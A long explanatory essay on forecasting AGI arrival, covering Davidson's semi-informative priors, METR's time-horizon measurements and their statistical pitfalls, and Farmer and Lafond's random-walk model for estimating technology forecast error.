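Setting N = 300 amounts to imagining one success and 299 failures before research begins. By the end of 2020 the forecast therefore rests on 363 failures, only 64 of them real. Those 64 lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The forecast depends almost entirely on the argument for the 299 imaginary failures, and it is very sensitive to the first-trial probability chosen. A first-trial probability of 1/50 gives 12% for 2036, 1/100 gives 8.9%, 1/1000 gives 1.5%, and 1/3000 gives 0.5%. This input is also easy to confuse with the forecast itself. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise careful guide to the model, states that Davidson's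 best guess for the first-trial probability is 4%, which is his result for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about 15% for that year.

The number of virtual successes matters much less. Suppose someone starts with an annual chance of 1/100 and then sees a hundred years of failure. With one virtual success, her estimate falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, as if she had been nearly certain how hard the problem was. With a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1100. Davidson finds the last two updates unreasonable. Within his preferred range, the choice of number changes the central forecast only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

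The start date also makes little difference to the forecast when the first-trial probability is low. Starting in 2000, when a computer comparable in power to the brain first became affordable, gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, since when people have arguably tried to automate their work, gives 3.1% if each year counts in proportion to the technological progress made in it. Technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so the years before 1956 amount to only about 139 trials. Counting every year equally would add almost 7,000 failures and reduce the forecast to 0.2%.

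### Where 1 in 300 comes from

To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson used four reference classes, each of which gave him an estimate or a limit.

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Such fields often succeed. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
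| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten of these, a high value for each would predict too many breakthroughs per decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two in history, and AGI in particular is less likely than any such development | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
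| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 unsolved conjectures falls in a given year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of sustained effort and a 50% chance within 299 years. Probabilities over these longer periods are easier to compare with history than the chance of success in one year, and Davidson derived several of his limits from them. For instance, he set his floor of 1/3000 by judging that a serious field has at least a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims in a century.

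Davidson has the best data for the class he considers least relevant, mathematical conjectures. Researchers at AI Impacts collected the conjectures without selecting them for difficulty, so the frequency of 1/170 is a real base rate, but proving a conjecture may not be much like building AGI. The class he trusts most has eleven members, all of them successes. Davidson acknowledges this selection bias and tries to correct for it in his cautious estimate, but the list can't be used to estimate how often serious fields fail. The third class has almost no data, and Davidson suspects it may contain no development with an impact as large as AGI's.

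He combined the four reference classes by judgement and settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100. He thought someone else's numbers could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested further classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. Past frequencies therefore narrow the first-trial probability somewhat, but the number still depends mostly on judgement. His range is nevertheless an improvement on Laplace's 1/2, which no reference class supports.

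### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so a year is a crude unit of research effort. In a second version of the model, each 1% increase in total researcher-years so far counts as a trial. Davidson assumed that research effort in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, as the effective number of researchers in the United States did from 1930 to 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so AI went through about two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field.

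Measured in years of typical growth, the period up to 2020 contains about 159 failures instead of 64, and the period from 2021 to 2036 contains about 40 trials instead of 16. With 299 imaginary failures as before, the chance of success is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future trials, but the forecast still rises because the number of imaginary failures stays the same. The growth rate is uncertain. Davidson's sources implied rates from 3% to 21%, which would give forecasts from 3% to 11%.

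A third version counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. This requires converting compute into an equivalent amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The total number of researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson assumed that one doubling of research was worth about five doublings of compute. The forecast is 7% if the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and about 13% if it costs $100 billion.

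He averaged this version with three others that use biological estimates, such as the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the whole of evolution, and reached 15%. Half the weight in that average goes to models that start counting trials only when a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. Few failures had occurred after that point by 2020, so they hardly lower these models' forecasts. Combining a high first-trial probability with a late start date gives some of the highest forecasts in the report, up to 28%.

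### How failure reweights rival priors

A forecaster who can't decide between several first-trial probabilities can give each some weight, but she must update the weights as failures accumulate. She multiplies each initial weight by the probability of the observed outcomes under its prior, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a prior has one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the probability of n failures in a row under that prior is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n).

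Suppose that in 1956 she gave half her weight to Laplace's rule (N = 2) and half to N = 300. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of 64 failures was 1/65, or 1.5%, and under the other prior it was 299/363, or 82%. The weight on Laplace's rule therefore falls to 1.5/(1.5 + 82), or about 2%. The combined forecast for 2036 is 4.5%, whereas a simple average of the two forecasts would have been 12%.

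The same method can include the possibility that AGI is impossible. A comment under the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* describes someone who starts with 20% on impossibility and 80% on Laplace's rule. By 2020 her weight on impossibility has risen above 90%, because Laplace's rule gave early success such a high probability. In Davidson's tables, this effect can even lower the forecast when the first-trial probability goes up. With 20% on impossibility, raising that probability from 1/50 to 1/10 reduces the forecast for 2036 from 7.9% to 5.9%, because the failures so far become stronger evidence that AGI is impossible. Davidson regards this as a reason to avoid such high values.

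But the record hardly helps us choose between priors that people might seriously hold. If priors of 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight, their weights after 64 failures are 39% and 61%. The first gives a probability of 8.9% by 2036 and the second gives 1.5%, so choosing between them requires going back to the reference classes.

Davidson's final forecast combines all three definitions of a trial and gives some weight to impossibility. He chose the initial weights by intuition, then updated them to account for the failures up to 2020.

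| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| Initial weight on years as trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

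In this model, researchers' long record of failing to build AGI rules out very high forecasts but can't justify very low ones, though people often cite it as a reason AGI must be far off. The low estimate of 1% comes almost entirely from having believed in 1956 that AGI was likely to take many centuries, because sixty-four failures only lower an annual chance from 1/1000 to 1/1064.

### Reviews and objections

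Davidson credits Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his report, with connecting virtual successes to reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members had all been about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident in her first-trial probability and use many virtual successes. She should use few if AGI loosely fits several classes that suggest different probabilities. Davidson's estimates and limits for the first-trial probability range from 1/3000 to 1/50, which supports his choice of a small number of virtual successes.

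Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter key assumptions throughout the text. Davidson states his four inputs at the start, but to check the reasoning behind the most important one, a reader has to read separate documents on each reference class.

Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure for such deep uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias will both say 50% for the next toss. Virtual successes capture part of the difference between them, since only the second person would change their answer after ten heads in a row. But a reader who sees only "8%" can't tell how easily new evidence would change it. Davidson's range of 1% to 18% is more helpful, although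 it shows how much the answer changes when he changes his inputs, and he doesn't say how likely the range is to be right.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* found one part of the model reasonable but rejected the first-trial probability, arguing that no clear-cut "first trial" exists and that the prior is therefore "useless". Nothing in particular happened in 1957 that could have produced AGI but didn't.

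Davidson replies in the report's twelfth appendix that the trials need not be real. Choosing the inputs amounts to choosing a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will require, and a person can judge that distribution directly. On this reading, "a first-trial probability of 1/300" is shorthand for beliefs such as a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort. He also argues that his results depend mainly on the inputs and would not change much with another type of distribution.

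This answers the complaint about the first trial, but the shape of the distribution is still a problem. In every distribution in the family, the annual chance of success is highest in the first year and falls after each failure. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objects that technology presumably improves, which should make AGI more likely over time. If so, the years are not exchangeable, because a success in the 2030s is more plausible than one in 1957.

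Davidson tested part of this objection with models in which AGI requires several independent achievements. In these models, the annual chance of AGI starts near zero, rises and later declines. He kept the chance of success within a hundred years at 25% and found that the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The increase is modest because he made no assumption about how many achievements were still missing in 2020.

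The family also can't represent a belief that AGI will almost certainly arrive before some limit. Someone who is confident that AGI will need more compute than a brain uses in two weeks, but no more than evolution used, should give equal probability to each tenfold increase between those amounts. Davidson's version of this model reserves 20% for amounts beyond the upper limit, and it gives a 15% or 29% probability of AGI by 2036, depending on how much companies spend. So the type of distribution matters for people who hold that belief, and Davidson recommends a model outside the family for them.

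A better test of the method would be its record on other technologies. Davidson suggested listing the inventions that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking whether his approach would have been well calibrated on them, but he left this for future research.

### The same forecast at the end of 2026

If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures since 1956, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. With N = 300 and years as trials, the forecast is then 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, compared with 4.2% at the end of 2020.

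Almost all of this fall occurs because only ten of the forecast's sixteen years remain. The six new failures lower the annual chance only from 1/364 to 1/370. If the forecaster looks sixteen years ahead again, as she did in 2020, her answer is still 4.2%.

Measured AI capability rose steeply over the same six years, but the forecast would still be 2.6% if AI systems had not improved at all since 2020. The model includes only whether AGI arrived, so a year that ends with a system just short of AGI counts as the same failure as a year that ends with one that can do almost nothing. Leaving out capability is even stranger when compute defines the trials, because training a much larger and more capable system adds many failures to the record unless that system is AGI.

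Davidson left this information out on purpose. He asked what someone should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual news of the resources spent on AI research and whether AGI existed yet. He noted that in 2021 the omission made his near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems were clearly nowhere near AGI. Anyone who was sure AGI would not arrive by 2025 could count those years as failures in advance, which lowered his central estimate from 8% to 4.6%. By 2026 the same omission may make the forecast too low, but we can't use the model to estimate by how much, because nothing in it connects the abilities of current systems to AGI.

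Davidson thinks this kind of prior is less useful than extrapolating the measured rate of progress when forecasting quantities such as the number of transistors on a chip. He offers the prior as a starting point for AGI. Someone who arrives at 5% can then consider whether everything the model ignored should raise or lower that number.

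## Choosing an indicator and extrapolating its trend

Davidson's prior leaves out everything people know about what AI systems can do. To use that knowledge, a forecaster needs an indicator whose past values she can extend into the future. Candidates include training compute, benchmark scores and revenue. These rise at very different rates, so the choice of indicator can move a forecast by years.

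### What an indicator needs

A good indicator has stable units, so a step of a given size means the same thing anywhere on the scale. It has room to rise well above its current value. The forecaster can state which level corresponds to the event she cares about and explain why. Companies can't easily raise the indicator without also bringing the event closer.

Training compute is measured in a stable unit, since an arithmetic operation in 2026 is the same as one in 2019, and only money, chips and electricity limit its growth. But it is only loosely tied to any event, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. As Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving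 about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, so a forecaster who extrapolated compute alone would have missed the change. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

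Benchmarks usually saturate, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to tell strong systems apart. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the only problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch declared the benchmark saturated. A forecaster had almost no trend to extrapolate in 2025, and fourteen months later the benchmark had no further progress to forecast. She couldn't simply extend the trend to a harder benchmark either, because performance on one benchmark reveals little about performance on another, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

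A score can also depend on the harness, which is the software that runs a model through a test and manages the model's inputs and memory. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's context-management features. Anyone who compares an older model's score on the standard harness with the 99.9% will mistake about 37 points that came from the harness for progress between models.

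Epoch's Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with the ceiling by combining many benchmarks on one scale, which harder tests extend upwards when systems saturate the old ones. But a point on the index has no meaning outside it, so a forecaster who extrapolates the index needs a second indicator to interpret the result. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed using its models' perplexity, or how badly they predict text, as a measure. This has the same problem, because nobody has established what perplexity would let a model replace a programmer.

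Revenue is measured in dollars, has no nearby ceiling, and presumably reflects work that customers find useful. But it depends on prices, marketing and how fast organisations adopt new tools, so it can rise without the technology improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how far spending and capability can diverge. The company valued its median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62% more than in September. But agents took seven months, from March to October, to double their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

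### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has become the most influential of these indicators because its unit, the time a task takes a person, is meaningful outside the test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

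The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had to estimate it. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system they fitted the curve

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

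Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes and an 80% horizon of 64 minutes, which makes β about 0.86. The formula then gives a 5% success rate on tasks that take a person 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. Nobody can check that figure, because no task in METR's suite is longer than about 30 hours.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), AI systems will complete a task they now complete half the time 80% of the time after the horizon doubles twice more, which would take about 14 months at the rate METR first measured.

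To find that rate, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives a constant doubling time. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), rising from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. They trusted this slope more than any single horizon because a suite with easier tasks raises every system's horizon but affects the slope less.

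The slope of the trend still depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 systems (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Partly as a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the two trends used mostly the same systems. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, so METR estimated the length of the rest.

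An extra hour of task length may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to distrust the fastest trends. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes on the new suite, so a trend that starts there includes much of the range where difficulty hardly changes.

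### What happened when systems outgrew the tasks

By early 2026 the best systems could complete most of METR's tasks, and the horizon estimates began to depend on details of the statistical method. The original method included a penalty on steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest systems, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) corrected this in March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

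After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In an analysis of its own method, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to nine hours, even though its results were now better. The system's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve fall more gradually, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Because the data included few long tasks, the curve's estimates for them depended heavily on results from short ones.

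Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about seven hours. Nearly all the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks, a type of work at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. METR found no sign that the model had memorised the public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them. Errors in the estimated task lengths add more uncertainty. METR's rough adjustment for these errors lowers the model's horizon by another 25% to 40%, though the true effect could be zero.

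With so few tasks, a company could also improve its result on purpose. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original data took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company that trained its models on similar tasks could raise their horizons, perhaps unintentionally, without making them much better at other work. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for longer horizons.

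METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the upper end is so high because METR brackets a system's ability between tasks it can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on the page where it publishes its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

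*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's next update, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI systems remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This gap matters for extrapolation because companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Most of METR's earlier tasks could be checked this way, so the time horizon may have risen faster than ability at other work.

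### Five doublings to a month of work

In METR's January figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A horizon of 167 hours is 31 times as long, or almost exactly five doublings. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so if the trend continues, the date when systems reach 167 hours depends only on the doubling time. METR gives three doubling times, based on systems released since 2024, 2023 and 2019. The table also includes horizons of one and three working years, at 2,000 hours per year.

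| Systems in the trend | Doubling time | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | 6,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 | May 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 | July 2029 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | Mid-2030 | May 2031 |

The forecasts for 167 hours are almost a year and a half apart, though they share a starting point and a method. They differ only in which past systems the forecaster treats as similar to future ones, so choosing a fitting window means choosing a reference class. A line fitted to data from 2019 onward puts GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, in the same class as the systems of 2027, while a line fitted from 2024 onward leaves out GPT-4, released in 2023, and everything before it.

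Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't settle which period to use. The class since 2024 is the closest match, but it is so small that one or two unusual systems can change the slope. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but no interval for the trend since 2024. In the original data, Kwa and colleagues found that the trend from 2023 to 2025 agreed fairly well with the trend since 2019, which gives some support to the longer window.

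A causal argument is more helpful here than a rule about the size of the class. *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats the faster recent trend as real but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. On this account, companies gained a lot by moving compute into reinforcement learning, and they can't keep increasing its share once it is a sizeable part of their spending. A forecaster who accepts this should use the short doubling time for the next year or so and a longer one after that. Someone who thinks AI systems are now speeding up AI research has a reason to expect the trend to accelerate instead.

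METR's study of Anthropic supports that second view, but its conclusion also depends on the choice of window. Anthropic's own capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and METR acknowledges that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The conclusion depends on the choice of models too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that one can argue from public models alone that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and most forecasters have no data on those.

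Leaving out systems can also distort the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits lines from 2019 and from 2023 and extends both to 167 and 2,000 hours. Following METR's rule, it excludes systems with horizons above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable numbers but removes the systems that improved most, which could make recent growth look slower than it was.

The starting value matters about as much as the window. The March correction makes little difference, because a 20% shorter horizon delays each date in the table by only one to two months. But if the forecaster starts from Opus 4.6 and uses the 131-day doubling time, the central estimate of 12 hours gives June 2027 for a horizon of 167 hours. The low end of METR's interval, 5 hours, gives late 2027, and the high end, 66 hours, gives the summer of 2026, which has already passed. The interval is wide enough that Opus 4.6 may have been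 no better than Opus 4.5. None of these dates allows for a change in the trend itself, and making that allowance requires evidence from other technologies.

### From a horizon to an event

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not answer the questions people usually ask. One of the measure's creators, writing for METR (2026) about its limitations, stresses that it is not the length of time an AI system can work independently. The horizon also reflects how long tasks take a newcomer. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on some of METR's own software problems. A task that takes a contractor 167 hours might therefore take an experienced colleague 9 to 33 hours.

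Naam argues that the gap between the benchmark and real work is even larger. From data that Google and OpenAI published about their own research, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he derives from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, roughly equal to the full increase from 320 minutes to 167 hours. If the gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecast by one to three years, depending on the doubling time, but Naam thinks the gap is growing.

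OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we put these rates into METR's formula, with the geometric midpoint of each range as the task length, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours. That is a doubling time of about five months, which is within the range of METR's trends. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. Two groups of tasks are too little data to fit a curve reliably, but the calculation suggests that Naam's conclusion depends on requiring 80% success. A forecaster has to decide how reliable a system must be for her event before choosing which trend to extend.

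The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has described METR's benchmark as "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). The project's forecasters explicitly link the benchmark to an event by choosing the horizon that an AI system would need to become an automated coder, able to take over the programming work at an AI company. Since no such system exists, they have to choose this number by judgement. In April 2026, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo reduced his estimate from three years to one. With the constant doubling times in the table, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by five to ten months.

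Witkin's objections help explain why the required horizon is so long. METR's original tasks have automatic scoring, involve no other agents and rarely penalize mistakes, while programmers at a company must coordinate with colleagues and avoid breaking things. A system might need a horizon of years on METR's tasks before it could do weeks of a company programmer's work. But systems also improved over time on the messier tasks in METR's suite, at a similar rate to the others, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

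The project also uses two other anchors, coding uplift (how much faster programmers work with AI) and revenue. Uplift is closer to the event than a benchmark score, but it is hard to measure. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. It estimated that the company's progress had sped up by about a factor of two.

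The shape of the curve can matter more than the required horizon. *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The idea is plausible, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one. Suppose that the first doubling takes D days and each later one takes 10% less. Then n doublings take

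$$D\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10D\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

The total time taken by the doublings never exceeds 10D, where D is the first doubling time, so the horizon becomes infinite after that period, whatever its starting value. With D at 131 days, that is about three and a half years. Under this model, reducing the required horizon from three years to one brings the forecast date forward by less than three months, compared with nearly seven months under constant doubling.

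In a 2025 critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model, titotal objected that assuming superexponential growth made the forecast almost insensitive to how capable AI systems currently were. Eli Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that the model contained some mistakes and promised to fix most of them, but maintained that automated coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He also challenged critics to produce a better forecast. The reply is a fair defence of publishing an explicit model, but it gives no evidence for superexponential growth. METR found that a constant doubling time fit the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date.

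Later data haven't settled whether growth is constant or superexponential. In August 2025 a forum commenter, tdko, argued that GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of that year. On Naam's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the curve. Both kinds of growth can fit a record this short and noisy, but they imply very different dates for reaching a horizon of several years.

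## Estimating forecast error from the history of many technologies

The dates for a 167-hour time horizon assume that METR's trend continues, and a few years of data on one technology are not enough to estimate how far off that assumption might be. Records of older technologies go back decades, so a forecaster can extrapolate each technology's trend from many past dates and measure how far off each forecast would have been.

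Cost trends can differ greatly between technologies. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Nuclear power became two or three times as expensive after its start in the 1950s, and coal costs about what it did in 1890. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ask how anyone knows that coal won't become much cheaper over the next twenty years while solar becomes more expensive. To answer this, they forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past dates and measure the errors.

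### Moore's law as a random walk

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. The general form of the law is that a technology's cost falls by roughly the same percentage each year, though the percentage varies between technologies. People usually fit it by drawing a straight line through the logarithms of past costs, much as METR did with time horizons. This treats each departure from the line as temporary, so after a bad year the cost should return to it.

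Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

where the drift μ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. A shock never wears off, so a shortage that raises the cost by 20% this year raises the expected cost in every later year by 20% too.

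To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster starts from the latest cost and adds τ times her estimate of the drift. She estimates the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes:

$$\hat{y}_{t+\tau} = y_t + \hat{\mu}\tau, \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}$$

The years in between cancel out, so only the first and last costs affect the estimate.

Her forecast can miss for two reasons. New shocks will accumulate over the next τ years, and since each has variance K², together they contribute τK². Past shocks also distorted her estimate of the drift. That estimate has variance K²/m, and because she multiplies it by τ, it contributes τ²K²/m. The variance of the error is therefore K²A, where

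$$A = \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

With m = 5, A is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead. At five years it is 10, half from future shocks and half from the misestimated drift. At twenty years it is 100, of which 80 comes from the misestimated drift. When a forecast extends much further ahead than the data go back, misestimating the trend therefore contributes more error than future shocks do.

She must also estimate K from the same few changes. If she divides her error by the estimated K and by √A, the result follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has fatter tails than the normal distribution because K may be larger than her estimate. With m = 5, a 95% range extends 2.8 times her estimate of K√A on either side of the forecast, compared with 2.0 times K√A if she knew K exactly.

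The distribution of these rescaled errors is the same for every technology and forecast horizon, so a forecaster can compare and pool errors from, for example, a three-year forecast for beer and a fifteen-year forecast for transistors. Most of the records contain only 10 to 25 years of data, too little for any single record to provide a convincing test.

### Testing the formula on past forecasts

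Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs fell by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals or metals. The others include transistors, wind turbines, milk and DNA sequencing.

They then made hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only data up to a past date and checked against what followed. For each possible starting year, they fitted the drift to the previous five changes and forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 8,212 hindcasts, of which 6,391 extended at most twenty years ahead. They chose such a short window to get more hindcasts, not because it gives the best forecasts.

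The 8,212 hindcasts amount to far fewer independent tests because many of them overlap. Forecasts for 1980 made in 1970 and in 1971 share four of the five yearly changes used to fit the drift, and also the nine changes from 1971 to 1980. An unusual year in 1975 would make both less accurate. Going by the lengths of the records, 278 of the hindcasts are for exactly ten years ahead, but one could choose only 35 of these without using any yearly change twice. Long records also dominate the total. The 79-year record for US milk accounts for 2,701 hindcasts, while DNA sequencing accounts for 28. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight makes no qualitative difference.

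They used surrogate data to allow for the overlap. For each technology, they simulated a random walk with the same number of years, drift and volatility as the real cost data, then made the same overlapping hindcasts on the simulated costs, repeating this thousands of times. The simulated errors overlap in the same way as the real ones, so their spread shows how much the average error would vary by chance if the model were true. If the real average error falls outside that spread, the model is wrong.

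The simple random walk failed this test, because the real squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed shocks to carry over, so that a share θ of one year's shock affects the next year's change as well. Such autocorrelation can arise simply because the data are yearly averages. In the formula for the error, A is then replaced by A*/(1 + θ²), where

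$$A^* = (1+\theta)^2 A - 2\theta\left(1+\frac{A}{m}\right)$$

With θ set to 0.63 for every technology, the model matched the average squared error at nearly all horizons up to twenty years, and its predictions were only slightly too low at one and two years. The distribution of errors also fitted, since between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets departed from the predicted distribution by more than the real data did.

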